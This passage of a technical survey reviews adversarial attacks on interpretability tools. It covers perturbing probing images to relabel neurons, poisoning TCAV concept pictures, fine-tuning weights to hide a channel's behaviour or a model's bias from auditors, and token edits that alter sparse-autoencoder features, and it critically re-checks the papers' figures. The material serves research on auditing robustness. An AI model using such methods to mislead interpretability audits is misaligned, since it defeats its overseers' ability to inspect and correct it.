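The software mattered as much as the algorithm. On ImageNet, Auto-PGD scored 97% in one library and 39.1% in its original code, which used a different loss by default. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) continues this work and presents the benchmark as a way to check whether a robustness test is reliable.

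Scionis and colleagues combine several solvers and keep the smallest perturbation that any of them finds. They chose the combinations using 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 passes per image, their L-infinity combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13. The differences were small, since both scored above 98% on all of these networks. The version with the fewest passes used 1,800 of its 4,000 for random restarts. The scores are relative to the best perturbations that the full set of solvers found, so every distance is an upper bound on the smallest possible distance.

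### Could these solvers relabel a neuron?

Srivastava and colleagues didn't use a minimum-norm solver, and both benchmarks cover only image classifiers. It is unclear whether anyone has applied such a solver to neuron labels.

| Solver | How it controls the size | Obstacle for neuron labels |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with bisection | Runs again at another budget | None, but needs many runs |
| Penalty methods | Adds a weighted size to the objective | Need a surrogate for the label, and a search for the weight |
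| DeepFool | Divides the remaining gap by the gradient's norm | The gradient of the IoU is zero almost everywhere |
| FMN | Shrinks or expands the budget after each step | Needs a surrogate and a label check at every step |
| PyGRANSO | Minimises the budget under explicit constraints | IoU scores jump, but the solver expects continuous constraints |

FMN looks like the most natural candidate. It needs a direction to move in, which the surrogate provides, and a check for success, which the labelling method provides. The attacker would have to take one step on all the altered images before checking the label, instead of finishing each image separately. For Network Dissection, the check would require little extra computation by the network, because each gradient step already computes the neuron's activations on the altered images, and those on the unaltered images never change. The attacker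 would only have to recompute the threshold and the IoU scores. MILAN would require more computation, because every check would also run its captioning network.

An untargeted attack on a neuron could also try each of the concepts with the next-highest IoU scores, instead of a single random target. Scionis and colleagues search for the nearest wrong class this way, aiming at each of the nine highest-scoring alternatives in turn.

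## How small a perturbation has been enough in experiments?

In 2023, Srivastava and colleagues found that changing each pixel value by at most 2/255 gave more than half of the tested neurons in the deeper layers a new Network Dissection label. Giving a neuron a label chosen in advance was much harder, and in most layers the attack failed more often than it worked even at 6/255. The researchers attacked VGG-16 trained on Places365, a collection of photographs sorted by kind of place, and ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where most classes are objects. They chose these networks, both already several years old, to match the earlier work on Network Dissection and MILAN.

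### Success rates by layer

For Network Dissection, the attacker altered fewer than 10% of Broden's images. The table shows the percentage of tested neurons for which the attack succeeded, with each network's layers listed from input to output.

| Layer | Untargeted, 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | Targeted, 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 conv1_2 | 47.73 | 52.27 | 54.55 | 2.27 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
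| VGG-16 conv2_2 | 4.08 | 22.45 | 38.78 | – | – | – |
| VGG-16 conv3_3 | 34.88 | 58.14 | 67.44 | 4.65 | 13.95 | 25.58 |
| VGG-16 conv4_3 | 57.45 | 95.74 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 29.79 | 46.81 |
| VGG-16 conv5_3 | 70.59 | 96.08 | 96.08 | 7.84 | 49.02 | 56.86 |
| ResNet-50 layer1 | 16.25 | 76.25 | 87.5 | 9.68 | 20.97 | 32.26 |
| ResNet-50 layer2 | 29.17 | 85.42 | 91.67 | 1.90 | 20.00 | 42.86 |
| ResNet-50 layer3 | 75.34 | 98.63 | 98.63 | 3.90 | 27.63 | 46.05 |
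| ResNet-50 layer4 | 79.35 | 98.63 | 98.63 | 2.70 | 22.97 | 32.43 |

Each successful attack gives an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that changes that neuron's explanation. The percentages are therefore lower bounds on the share of tested neurons that can be relabeled within the budget. For at least 70.59% of the tested neurons in conv5_3, VGG-16's last convolutional layer, an untargeted attack needs a perturbation of no more than 2/255. A better attack might raise that percentage.

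Deeper layers were mostly easier to attack, possibly in part because a single activation in conv5_3 depends on a region of 196 by 196 pixels, while one in conv1_2 depends on only 5 by 5, so many more tiny changes can add up in the deeper layer. But at 2/255, conv1_2 neurons changed label more often than conv3_3 neurons, and the most resistant layer was conv2_2, which Srivastava and colleagues report only in their appendix. In conv1_2, tripling the budget raised the untargeted rate by just seven points, so something other than the size of the perturbation probably limits the attack there.

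The paper's text slightly overstates the targeted results. It reports a success rate above 50% "in higher layers" at 6/255, but only conv5_3 reached that rate. In ResNet-50, no layer exceeded 46.05%.

The attack's objective includes only one neuron, so each success presumably used its own set of altered images. The percentages therefore don't mean that a single altered dataset relabelled most of a layer. To hide ten incriminating neurons, a developer would need one dataset that works for all of them, and the perturbations for different neurons could interfere with one another. Srivastava and colleagues don't report how attacking one neuron affected the labels of the others.

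### How many neurons did they test?

Srivastava and colleagues don't give the number of neurons behind these percentages, but one can infer it from them. The five distinct rates for conv5_3 equal 36, 49, 4, 25 and 29 out of 51. The rates for conv1_2 fit 44 neurons, and the layer has only 64 channels, which rules out larger multiples of 44. The rates for conv2_2, conv3_3 and conv4_3 fit 49, 43 and 47. For the layers other than conv1_2, multiples of these numbers would fit too, but samples of similar size seem more likely. In ResNet-50 the implied samples are larger, from 48 to about 105.

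VGG-16's conv5_3 has 512 channels, so the tests probably covered a tenth of them. If the 51 neurons were a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals (by Wilson's method) would be:

| Result in conv5_3 | Implied count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 2/255 | 36 of 51 | 57–81% |
| Untargeted, 4/255 | 49 of 51 | 87–99% |
| Targeted, 4/255 | 25 of 51 | 36–62% |
| Targeted, 6/255 | 29 of 51 | 43–70% |

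Under this assumption, the finding that an untargeted attack at 4/255 relabels most of conv5_3 is well supported, but it is uncertain whether a targeted attack works on more than half of the layer at either budget. The paper doesn't explain how the neurons were picked. If they were picked for their clear labels, for example, little could be inferred from the intervals about the rest of the layer.

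### Unit 191

In their main demonstration, Srivastava and colleagues changed the label of unit 191 in conv5_3 from "bus" to "bed" by adding perturbations of size 3/255 to 2,532 of Broden's 63,296 images. The false label had an IoU of 0.17, higher than the original label's 0.15.

Bau and colleagues describe IoU as a confidence score that is comparable across networks. An auditor who used it that way would trust "bed" slightly more than "bus". The false labels in the other two examples also had IoUs well above the 0.04 a unit needs to count as a detector. Unit 191 became "food" with an IoU of 0.11 under a perturbation of 5/255, and unit 482 went from "pot" with an IoU of 0.07 to "stove" with an IoU of 0.10.

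Targeted attacks at 4/255 worked on about half of the tested neurons in unit 191's layer, so unit 191 wasn't an extreme case. That rate may depend on which targets the attacker chose, and the paper doesn't list the targets.

The attack on MILAN changed the same neuron's description from "buses" to "beds" by altering 800 images with perturbations of 3/255. The loss of accuracy stayed under 2%, but Srivastava and colleagues measured it only for this neuron. Hiding several neurons at once might require altering more images, which could make the loss easier to notice.

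### Random noise as a baseline

If random changes of the same size relabelled as many neurons, the optimisation would be contributing nothing. Srivastava and colleagues added three kinds of noise to the probing images. Bernoulli noise, which has only two possible values at each pixel, usually changed the most Network Dissection labels. They compared it with their attack at a level of 6/255, or about 0.024. The appendix gives Bernoulli results for the levels on either side:

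| VGG-16 layer | Noise, 0.02 | Noise, 0.03 | Untargeted attack, 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv3_3 | 0% | 0% | 67.44% |
| conv4_3 | 2.54% | 5.66% | 100% |
| conv5_3 | 12.50% | 21.68% | 96.08% |

The noise covered the whole dataset, while the attack covered less than a tenth of it, so the attack's advantage is larger than it appears in the table. The noise percentages are consistent with a count over all 256 or 512 channels of each layer, which makes them more precise than the attack percentages. The two columns may therefore describe different mixes of neurons, but that probably doesn't explain gaps this wide.

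The abstract reports that noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 changes the concepts of up to 28% of neurons. That figure is for MILAN, with Gaussian noise and neurons in conv5_3. The same noise changed 6% for Network Dissection. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, and in an image with 150,528 colour values, the largest change will typically be about 4.5 standard deviations, or 23/255. This noise is therefore much larger by the L-infinity norm than any of the designed perturbations.

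### When has a MILAN description changed?

Srivastava and colleagues count a MILAN description as changed if its F1-BERT score against the original is 0.642 or lower. They set this cut-off so that false positives equalled false negatives among 500 random pairs of descriptions they had judged by hand.

The paper's examples include both kinds of error. A change from "doors" to "wall" scores 0.858 and counts as no change, although doors and walls are different things. A change from "blue areas in pictures" to "blue skies" scores 0.552 and counts as a success, although the new phrase could describe many of the same regions. The paper doesn't report how many of the 500 pairs the rule misclassified.

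When the rule misses as many real changes as it wrongly adds, its total is correct, but the same error rates give a wrong total if fewer pairs differ. Suppose 250 of the 500 pairs truly differed and the rule misjudged 25 of those and 25 of the unchanged pairs. It would count 250 changes, which is correct. If only 50 of the 500 pairs differed, the same error rates would lead it to count 45 of those plus 45 of the 450 unchanged pairs, for a total of 90. The rates for weak noise may be inflated in this way, though less so if many unchanged descriptions stay identical word for word.

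A low score also doesn't mean the new description is worse. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, MILAN's average agreement with human descriptions was between 0.27 and 0.52, depending on the test. If the two scales match, as the low scores in both papers suggest, MILAN's description of a neuron on clean images usually differs from a person's by more than the cut-off requires. Some other papers use a different scale. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), which introduced Describe-and-Dissect, gives MILAN an average of about 0.85. In that paper, calling every neuron "depictions" also scored better against the human descriptions than any real method, because a generic word is fairly close to everything.

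Which changes are harmful depends on how someone uses the descriptions. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* includes an audit of networks trained on photographs with blurred faces. The researchers searched for neurons whose descriptions contained "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" or "mouth", inspected them, and found 142 that still responded to faces. An attacker could hide a neuron from this search by removing these words from its description, whatever the F1-BERT score. A change from "plants" to "green grass" would not affect the search.

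### Results for MILAN

For untargeted attacks on MILAN, the tables give average F1-BERT scores instead of success rates. In conv5_3, the average was 0.54 at 2/255, 0.46 at 4/255 and 0.47 at 6/255. In conv1_2, it never fell below 0.86, so most of those descriptions probably kept their meaning. In ResNet-50's last group of layers, the average rose slightly with the budget, from 0.41 to 0.42 and then 0.44, although Srivastava and colleagues describe a consistent decrease. With standard deviations of about 0.3, the rise is probably noise, and the attack may already have had most of its possible effect there at 2/255.

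Targeted attacks on MILAN worked on at most 40% of the neurons in VGG-16. An attack counts as a failure if the new description isn't close enough to the target phrase, even if the description changed completely. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the limit to the number of altered images, which the attacker has to set by hand. If they are right, tuning that number for each neuron might raise the success rate.

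### Which concepts are easiest to change?

In the untargeted attacks on VGG-16, every tested neuron labelled with an object, an object part, a scene or a material got a new label. Neurons labelled with textures and colours kept their labels more often. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that higher-level concepts are more vulnerable. However, texture and colour labels are more common in the early layers, which were harder to attack, and the paper doesn't separate the effect of concept type from the effect of layer. Some categories also contain few neurons, because fewer than 250 were divided among six categories.

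The 10% limit on altered images may also make colour labels harder to change. The attacker can alter every image of a typical object class, but only about a tenth of the images of a typical colour, because colours appear in nearly all of Broden's images. Colour labels might be less robust against someone who can alter the whole dataset, such as the developer who supplies it.

### Attacks without concept annotations

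When the attacker has no concept masks and uses the neurons' own activation masks instead, the attack on Network Dissection is much weaker:

| Budget | Labels changed in conv4_3 | Labels changed in conv5_3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 5.41% | 5.13% |
| 4/255 | 8.11% | 23.08% |
| 6/255 | 13.51% | 46.15% |

According to the paper's main text, which cites the appendix, this version changes more than 60% of neurons in the higher layers at 6/255. But the highest rate in the appendix table is 46.15%, given as 45% in the appendix text. The table's rates are consistent with samples of 37 and 39 neurons, and the highest would be 18 successes out of 39. Unless a correction explains the difference, the appendix result is preferable to the 60% claim.

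Srivastava and colleagues infer that keeping the similarity function secret is no defence. This is reasonable at a perturbation of 6/255, where the explanations of nearly half the tested neurons in conv5_3 still changed. At 2/255, though, withholding the masks reduced the attack's success rate from 70.59% to 5.13%. Secrecy could force an attacker to use larger perturbations, but it wouldn't help against a developer who already has the annotations.

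### Does the target term help?

For untargeted attacks, Srivastava and colleagues compared the full objective with a simpler one that only lowers the activation on the source concept. In conv5_3, the simpler objective changed 38.46% of labels at 2/255 and 53.85% at both larger budgets, while the full objective changed 70.59% and 96.08%. In conv1_2 and conv2_2, the simpler objective changed no labels.

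The source-only percentages are consistent with samples of only 13 neurons each in conv4_3 and conv5_3, and 15 in conv3_3. In conv5_3 at 4/255, seven successes out of 13 give a 95% interval of 29% to 77%. The full objective's interval is 87% to 99%, which is good evidence that it does better there. In conv4_3 at 2/255, the source-only rate of 53.85% and the full-objective rate of 57.45% are effectively equal with samples this small. On MILAN, the full objective gave the lower average score in 14 of 15 comparisons, often by a small margin.

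### Later tests

No one seems to have published a replication of these experiments. The attack also appears to be untested on CLIP-Dissect and on vision transformers, the type of network behind many newer vision models.

The closest later test changed the probing dataset at random rather than adversarially. Yan and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2023 paper, labelled neurons of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 using 100 resampled copies of the dataset. Each copy has as many images as the original, drawn at random with replacement, so it repeats some images and leaves out about 37% of them. Network Dissection's labels were more stable across the copies than CLIP-Dissect's, possibly because Network Dissection uses the position of each concept within the image.

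If a neuron's label changes under resampling alone, with no pixels altered, its lead over the next concept must be small, and a tiny perturbation may be enough to change it. Srivastava and colleagues don't report how large the leads were before their attacks, so some of their successes at 2/255 may involve labels that were already unstable. Attacking only neurons whose labels stay the same under resampling would show how much of the success rate comes from unstable labels.

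Labelling methods have spread to newer models. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) applies CLIP-Dissect to vision transformers and counts a neuron as labelled only if its similarity score exceeds a threshold. An attacker could therefore hide a labelled neuron by pushing its score below the threshold, without producing a false label. Bouanani and colleagues label channels of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 by their average activation over the whole image, and also test their method on photographs of skin lesions. Average activations have no mask or quantile threshold, so an attacker has one fewer source of jumps to exploit. It is an open question whether smaller perturbations would then be enough.

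Attacks on other kinds of explanation also work on newer models. Babadi and Karimipour describe their work as the first systematic demonstration of targeted manipulation of CLIP's heat maps that preserves the model's predictions. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that tiny changes to a language model's input could, in most scenarios, alter the concepts a sparse autoencoder detects, with little effect on the model's own activations. Their attack changes which features are active for an input, whereas the 2023 attack changes the name given to a neuron.

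## Can explanations of model components be changed in other ways?

Researchers have changed explanations by altering the images that define a concept, the network's weights, or the text that a language model reads. In most of these attacks, they either limited the size of the alteration in advance or set no limit, then measured how much the explanation changed. Only one attack has finding the smallest alteration as its main goal, and it changes a prediction rather than a neuron's label.

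### The images that define a concept

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) measures whether a chosen concept matters to a class, whereas Network Dissection looks for a concept that matches a given neuron. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, with stripes and zebras as their main example.

The user collects pictures of stripes and a set of random pictures. The network turns each picture into a list of activations at some layer, and a linear classifier learns to separate the two groups. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the boundary between them and points towards the striped side. For a picture x of a zebra, the sensitivity is

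S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the layer's activations and h computes the "zebra" score from them. If S is positive, a small step in the striped direction raises the score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S is positive. Any set of pictures produces some vector, even a meaningless one, so Kim and colleagues train the classifier many times, typically 500, with different random pictures. They accept the concept only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5.

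A few dozen pictures can define a concept, and many analysts may reuse the same set. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, therefore call these pictures a single point of failure. Their attack leaves the network, the random pictures and the zebra pictures alone, and adds a perturbation δ to each concept picture:

minimise ‖f(x + δ) − μ‖
subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

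Here μ is the average activation of 1,000 unrelated pictures or, in a targeted attack, of pictures of another concept. Like the attack on probing images, this attack uses PGD on a surrogate objective, which doesn't include the TCAV score.

Brown and Kvinge attacked 40 striped pictures on InceptionV1, an older convolutional network, and measured the average of S instead of the fraction of positive values. At four layers, the average fell from between 0.66 and 0.90 to between 0.17 and 0.44, whichever layer they targeted. It stayed above zero, so the attack weakened the link between stripes and zebras but did not reverse it. At the layer with the highest score, random noise alone lowered the average from 0.90 to 0.62, more than half the drop caused by the attack on that layer. At the other three layers, noise lowered it by at most 0.08.

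A targeted attack moved pictures of corgis towards the average for honeycomb textures. "Corgi" then appeared important to the honeycomb class at every layer tested. The perturbations also partly carry over between networks. Striped pictures altered using InceptionV1 lowered the score on MobileNetV2 and on all but one of the tested blocks of a vision transformer, so an attacker may not need access to the auditor's network.

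The altered pictures also distorted the results of faceted feature visualization, a method for explaining single neurons. It generates a picture that strongly activates a neuron, using a concept vector to steer the picture towards a chosen concept. Two runs with different clean striped pictures were 0.26 apart on a standard measure of distance between sets of images, while the run with altered pictures was 1.34 and 1.39 from them. Of the results for concept pictures, this is the closest to relabelling a neuron, because the picture that represents the neuron changes while the neuron does not.

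### The images that do not show the concept

The vector v also depends on the pictures chosen to represent everything other than the concept. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) studies this dependence, partly through PatternCAV, a simple version of v equal to the average activation of the concept pictures minus that of the other pictures.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the striped pictures have average activations (2, 1). The class score rises with the first neuron and falls equally fast with the second, so its gradient is (1, −1). If the other pictures average (1, 1), then v = (1, 0) and the sensitivity is 1. If they average (2, 0), then v = (0, 1) and the sensitivity is −1. Stripes now seem to count against the class, although the network and the striped pictures have not changed.

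Schnoor and colleagues show that PatternCAV has the expected value μ_c − μ_o and the covariance Σ_c/n_c + Σ_o/n_o. Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations, n is the number of pictures, and the subscripts c and o stand for concept pictures and other pictures. Collecting more pictures reduces the covariance, but v still depends on μ_o. The significance test has the same limitation, because if all 500 random sets come from the same source, their scores can agree and still reflect that source.

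Their attack changes the concept vector directly. For each of three CIFAR-10 classes, they choose a side of the boundary, then adjust the vector so that as many of the class's activations as possible fall on that side. On a ResNet-18, the distributions of the sensitivities shifted with the choice of sides. Because the attack has no limit on how far the vector may move, it illustrates a worst case and doesn't show how small a change to real pictures would be enough.

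### The weights of the network

A developer who supplies a model can alter the model itself. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, fine-tuned networks so that the images that most activate a channel changed while the predictions stayed nearly the same. People often interpret a channel by looking at these top images, and MILAN bases its descriptions on them. The images themselves stay fixed. The attacker chooses new weights θ to

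minimise α · L_attack(θ) + (1 − α) · L_keep(θ)

The second loss penalises differences between the outputs of the new network and those of the original. For the first, let a_j(x) be the squared L2 norm of channel j's activation map on image x. The push-down attack uses

L_attack = Σ_j Σ_{x in top_j} a_j(x)

where top_j holds the ten images that originally activated channel j most. This pushes their activations towards zero and doesn't specify which images should replace them. The push-up attack uses 100 decoys from one class, such as goldfish:

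L_attack = Σ_j Σ_x Σ_{d in decoys} max(0, a_j(x) − a_j(d))

This loss is zero only when no training image activates any channel more strongly than a decoy does.

If the attacker wants to change only one channel, there is a trivial solution, which is to switch it off. That cost AlexNet 0.2 points of accuracy, while a push-down attack on a single channel cost 0.04. Switching off a whole layer would ruin the network, so attacking every channel in a layer is a harder test. These are the averages over the channels of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer:

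| Fine-tuning | Accuracy | Rank correlation | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an attack | 56.5% | 0.969 | 0.001 |
| Push-down | 56.2% | 0.530 | 0.249 |
| Push-up | 56.3% | 0.654 | 0.150 |

The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) compares how a channel orders a large set of images before and after the attack. A value of 0.530 means about three quarters of all pairs of images kept their order. The last column is a CLIP-based measure of how much less the new top images resemble the old ones, relative to the usual resemblance between channels. One channel's top images changed from mostly peacocks to green snakes and a police van, although its rank correlation was 0.639. The top ten images are a tiny part of a channel's behaviour, so an attacker can replace them and leave most of the rest unchanged.

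Early layers were harder to change, as they were in the attack on probing images. The change in meaning was only 0.043 in the first layer. Nanfack and colleagues suggest that this is partly because an early layer has few or no earlier weights to adjust, and partly because later layers depend on the edges and colours it detects.

### Did the old behaviour move to another channel?

A network could satisfy the push-down loss by exchanging two channels along with their outgoing connections. Every prediction would stay the same and both channels would get new top images, but the network would contain the same detectors as before. Nanfack and colleagues call this the whack-a-mole problem. In the preprint of the same title, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) define a check for channel j:

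W_j = max over i ≠ j of sim(old j, new i) / max over i ≠ j of sim(old j, old i)

The numerator uses the altered channel that most resembles the old channel j. The denominator accounts for channels that were already similar before the attack. If the behaviour has moved, W_j should be well above 1.

With CLIP similarity between top images, the average W was 0.963 after the push-down attack and 0.999 after fine-tuning without an attack, so there is no sign of a general exchange. The version based on rank correlation is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning without an attack barely changed the channels, so W should also be about 1 here, but the published value is 0.058. That column of the table may therefore contain a different quantity. The check also compares only single channels, so it could miss old behaviour that had spread across a combination of channels, as in the rotation that Bau and colleagues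 applied to AlexNet.

A developer could use this attack to hide a model's bias. Nanfack and colleagues took the neurons in AlexNet's second-to-last layer whose MILAN descriptions related to people, and trained them to respond more similarly to pictures of men and women. The images that most activated these neurons became more balanced, but the network's bias hardly changed. For the class "baseball player", the gap between men and women in the share of players correctly recognised fell from 76.9 to 73.1 percentage points, and overall accuracy stayed at about 56.5%.

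### From single channels to circuits

Push-down and push-up hardly changed the synthetic pictures that activate a channel most strongly, so an auditor could check the top images against them. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) defeated this check with an attack called ProxPulse. The attack fine-tunes the network so that a channel responds strongly to a target image and to everything within a small L2 distance of it. Gradient ascent, which generates the synthetic pictures, then tends to end up in this region, and the target also becomes a top image. On AlexNet's fifth layer, the attack changed both the synthetic pictures and the top images, and the network's accuracy was 56.0%.

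They then tested whether the attack also distorted the analysis of circuits, which are small groups of connected channels that compute one channel's output. Their method scores each filter weight w by |w · ∂f/∂w|, where f is the output of the channel under study. It then averages the scores within each small filter and keeps the filters with the highest averages. ProxPulse changed the ranking of the filters only slightly for ten randomly chosen channels. When they kept only 30% of the parameters, the false pattern almost disappeared from the synthetic picture. The attack seems to add a minor component that pruning removes.

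A second attack, CircuitBreaker, targets the ranking of filters. It penalises the network whenever a previously important filter still outranks a previously unimportant one, while a ProxPulse term keeps the final channel's synthetic picture unchanged. This produced a different but still plausible circuit for the same channel, with accuracy close to the original 56.5%. However, Nanfack and colleagues attacked the circuits one at a time, and had less success attacking several at once without losing accuracy.

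None of the attacks on weights minimizes the change to them, and the "smallest" change would also be hard to define. In a ReLU network, multiplying all the weights and the bias leading into a channel by 10 and dividing the weights leading out by 10 changes the weights greatly but leaves the network's outputs exactly the same. L_keep avoids this problem by comparing outputs, which are also what a user would notice.

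### The features of a language model

Li and colleagues change the text that a language model reads and keep both the model and its sparse autoencoder fixed. The attacker may replace one token (a word or part of a word) or add one at the end. In an untargeted attack, the goal is to make the active features differ from those of the original text, while in a targeted attack it is to make them match those of an unrelated text. Each attack can be aimed at the whole set of active features or at a single feature, which gives four settings.

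For whole sets of features, the attack measures what share of the k most active features two texts have in common. This overlap changes in jumps, like IoU, so the attack uses the gradient of a smooth loss to propose replacement tokens, then tries a batch of them and keeps the one that scores best on the overlap itself. Unlike the attack on probing images, it checks its actual objective at every step.

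The main results are for the open model Gemma2-9B, on harmful requests of 10 to 20 tokens. A one-token change cut the overlap with the original text's features to about 20–30%. In the targeted setting, it nearly doubled the overlap with the features of an unrelated harmless text, from a starting value below 30%. Li and colleagues averaged these figures over every position in the text, so an attacker who picked the best position would do better.

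When targeting single features, the attack could switch over 60% of the selected features on or off, and about 90% when the aim was to turn a feature off. It consistently failed to turn on the features that a text activated least. Many of these are probably dead, meaning that no input activates them.

When another language model replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap with the original features also fell by about 30%, so some of the drop under attack reflects general instability. However, no synonym switched any of the selected single features on or off, which is better evidence than the drop in overlap that the search for tokens matters.

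To test whether the language model had been misled, Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers on its activations to detect broad properties, such as whether a request is harmful. On altered texts, these classifiers missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often. This shows that the model still represented the property, but it doesn't show how much the activations changed. They must have changed somewhat, because the autoencoder computes its features from them. A one-token change to a 15-token request is easy to see, unlike a change of 2/255 to a photograph.

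### Concepts inside the classifier

A concept bottleneck model explains its prediction with the same concept values it uses to compute it. One network estimates a value between 0 and 1 for each named concept, such as "curved beak", and a second map computes the class from these values alone. Training on annotated images fixes the concepts' names. In *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, Sridhar (2026) looks for the smallest change to the concept values that changes the class, so the attack does not change the labels of the model's components.

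Sridhar assumes that the second map is linear, with weights w_k and a bias b_k for each class k. If the current class y leads the target class t by a margin β, the smallest change in the L2 norm that produces a tie is

δ = β · (w_t − w_y) / ‖w_t − w_y‖₂²

and its size is β/‖w_t − w_y‖₂. This is the rule from the earlier linear example, with the L2 norm in place of the L1 norm. An exact formula exists because the attack starts after the deep network. To produce δ by changing pixels, the attacker would again have to work through a non-convex network, and some combinations of concept values may not correspond to any image.

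The formula ignores the limits on the concept values. Suppose β = 1, w_t − w_y = (3, 4) and the current concepts are (0.95, 0.5). The formula gives δ = (0.12, 0.16), with norm 0.2, but this would raise the first concept to 1.07, above the maximum of 1. The first concept can rise only by 0.05, so the second must rise by 0.2125, and the norm becomes 0.218. The formula also considers only one rival class, so a third class may get the highest score instead of the target.

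Sridhar's main claim is that SPECTRA, a training method that rewards large values of this norm, raised the smallest successful perturbation from 0.46 to over 4,200 while reducing accuracy by at most 2.2%. The test model had 312 concepts and 15 bird species. Each concept value lies between 0 and 1, so two concept vectors can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. A perturbation of 4,200 is about 238 times as long as the largest possible change to the concept vector.

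A lack of successful attacks can't explain the figure either. If the classifier assigns any allowed concept vector to another species, moving to that vector is a successful attack, and that vector is at most 17.7 away. The smallest perturbation could exceed 17.7 only if the classifier gave the same answer for every bird, and it could hardly keep its accuracy that way.

The large number may come from the way Sridhar handles the other classes. By default, the algorithm uses a matrix pseudoinverse, which makes the target class lead every other class by the same tiny amount, even classes it already leads easily. Suppose the target trails the current class by 1 and leads a third class by 10, with weight differences (1, 0) and (0, 1). A change of (1, 0) ties the target with the current class. The pseudoinverse gives (1, −10) because it also removes the target's lead over the third class, and the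 norm rises from 1 to about 10. Training that widens the gaps between classes could inflate this number without making attacks any harder, but whatever the cause, 4,200 is not the size of the smallest possible attack.

### Which attacks look for a smallest change?

| Attack | What the attacker alters | What stays fixed | Limit or objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and Kvinge | Concept pictures | Network and all other pictures | L-infinity change of at most 8/255 |
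| Schnoor and colleagues | Concept vector | Network and class images | No limit |
| Push-down and push-up | Weights | Images, and outputs approximately | Penalty on changed outputs |
| ProxPulse and CircuitBreaker | Weights | Images, and outputs approximately | Penalty on changed outputs |
| Li and colleagues | One token of text | Language model and autoencoder | Edit distance of 1 |
| Sridhar | Concept values | Map from concepts to classes | Smallest L2 change |

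Only Sridhar's problem is written in the minimum-norm form. It is a classification attack on an interpretable layer, so it resembles the neuron-label problem more in its mathematics than in its subject.

Edit distance counts whole tokens, so the smallest possible change is one token, and every successful attack on language-model features is automatically the smallest by that measure. But the measure treats a synonym and an unrelated word as equally large changes. Under a finer measure, such as the difference in meaning between the original token and its replacement, successful attacks could differ in size, and the smallest would have to be found.

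Brown and Kvinge's attack would be the easiest to convert into a search for the smallest perturbation. TCAV's significance test already gives a yes-or-no outcome, which could serve as the constraint, and the L-infinity budget could become the quantity to minimize. Repeating the attack at smaller budgets would give an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that makes stripes seem irrelevant to zebras.

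## Can it be proved that no small perturbation changes the explanation?

This can be proved for a very simple neuron, but no one seems to have published such a proof for the label of a neuron in a deep network. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given budget changes the outcome. It gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that works, while a successful attack gives an upper bound.

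For the linear neuron from the earlier sections, with weights (2, −1, 1), the two bounds are equal. Its activation was 1.8 on the picture of a bus and 1.4 on the picture of a bed. If no pixel value changes by more than 0.04, each activation moves by at most 4 × 0.04 = 0.16. The activation on the bus then stays between 1.64 and 1.96 and the activation on the bed between 1.24 and 1.56, so the label is "bus" whatever the attacker does. The same argument works for every budget below 0.05, and the attack worked for every budget above it. For unit 191 of VGG-16, the attack gives an upper bound of 3/255, but there is no published lower bound.

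Kwiatkowska and Zhang note that computing the exact size of the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's output is intractable for large networks, so many methods instead prove that a smaller budget is safe. A method is sound if all its certificates are true, and complete if it never returns "unknown". The fast methods are sound but incomplete, so when one fails to certify a budget, an attack within that budget may or may not exist.

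### Bounding what a network can output

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, one layer at a time. In a small network that Kwiatkowska and Zhang use as an example, the inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
a = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂)

Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so z₁ and z₂ lie between 0 and 2, and a is at most 2 + 3·2 = 8. The true maximum is 6. z₁ and z₂ can't both be 2, because z₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1 and z₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ is −1. The interval method misses this because it keeps only the limits of each neuron.

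Linear bound propagation keeps the connection by expressing each limit as a formula in the inputs. If the input h of a ReLU can be anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l)

With l = −2 and u = 2, this gives z₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and z₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. Adding the first to three times the second gives z₁ + 3z₂ ≤ 2x₁ − x₂ + 4, which is at most 7. This limit is closer to the true maximum because the x₂ terms partly cancel. A ReLU that stays on or off throughout the allowed range needs no approximation, so the bounds tend to be tighter for small budgets.

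### Certificates for heat maps

The same arithmetic can bound how far a gradient map changes. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) computes ranges for the neurons from the input to the output, then ranges for the derivatives from the output back to the input. The ranges for the derivatives at the input form a box that contains every map an attacker could produce.

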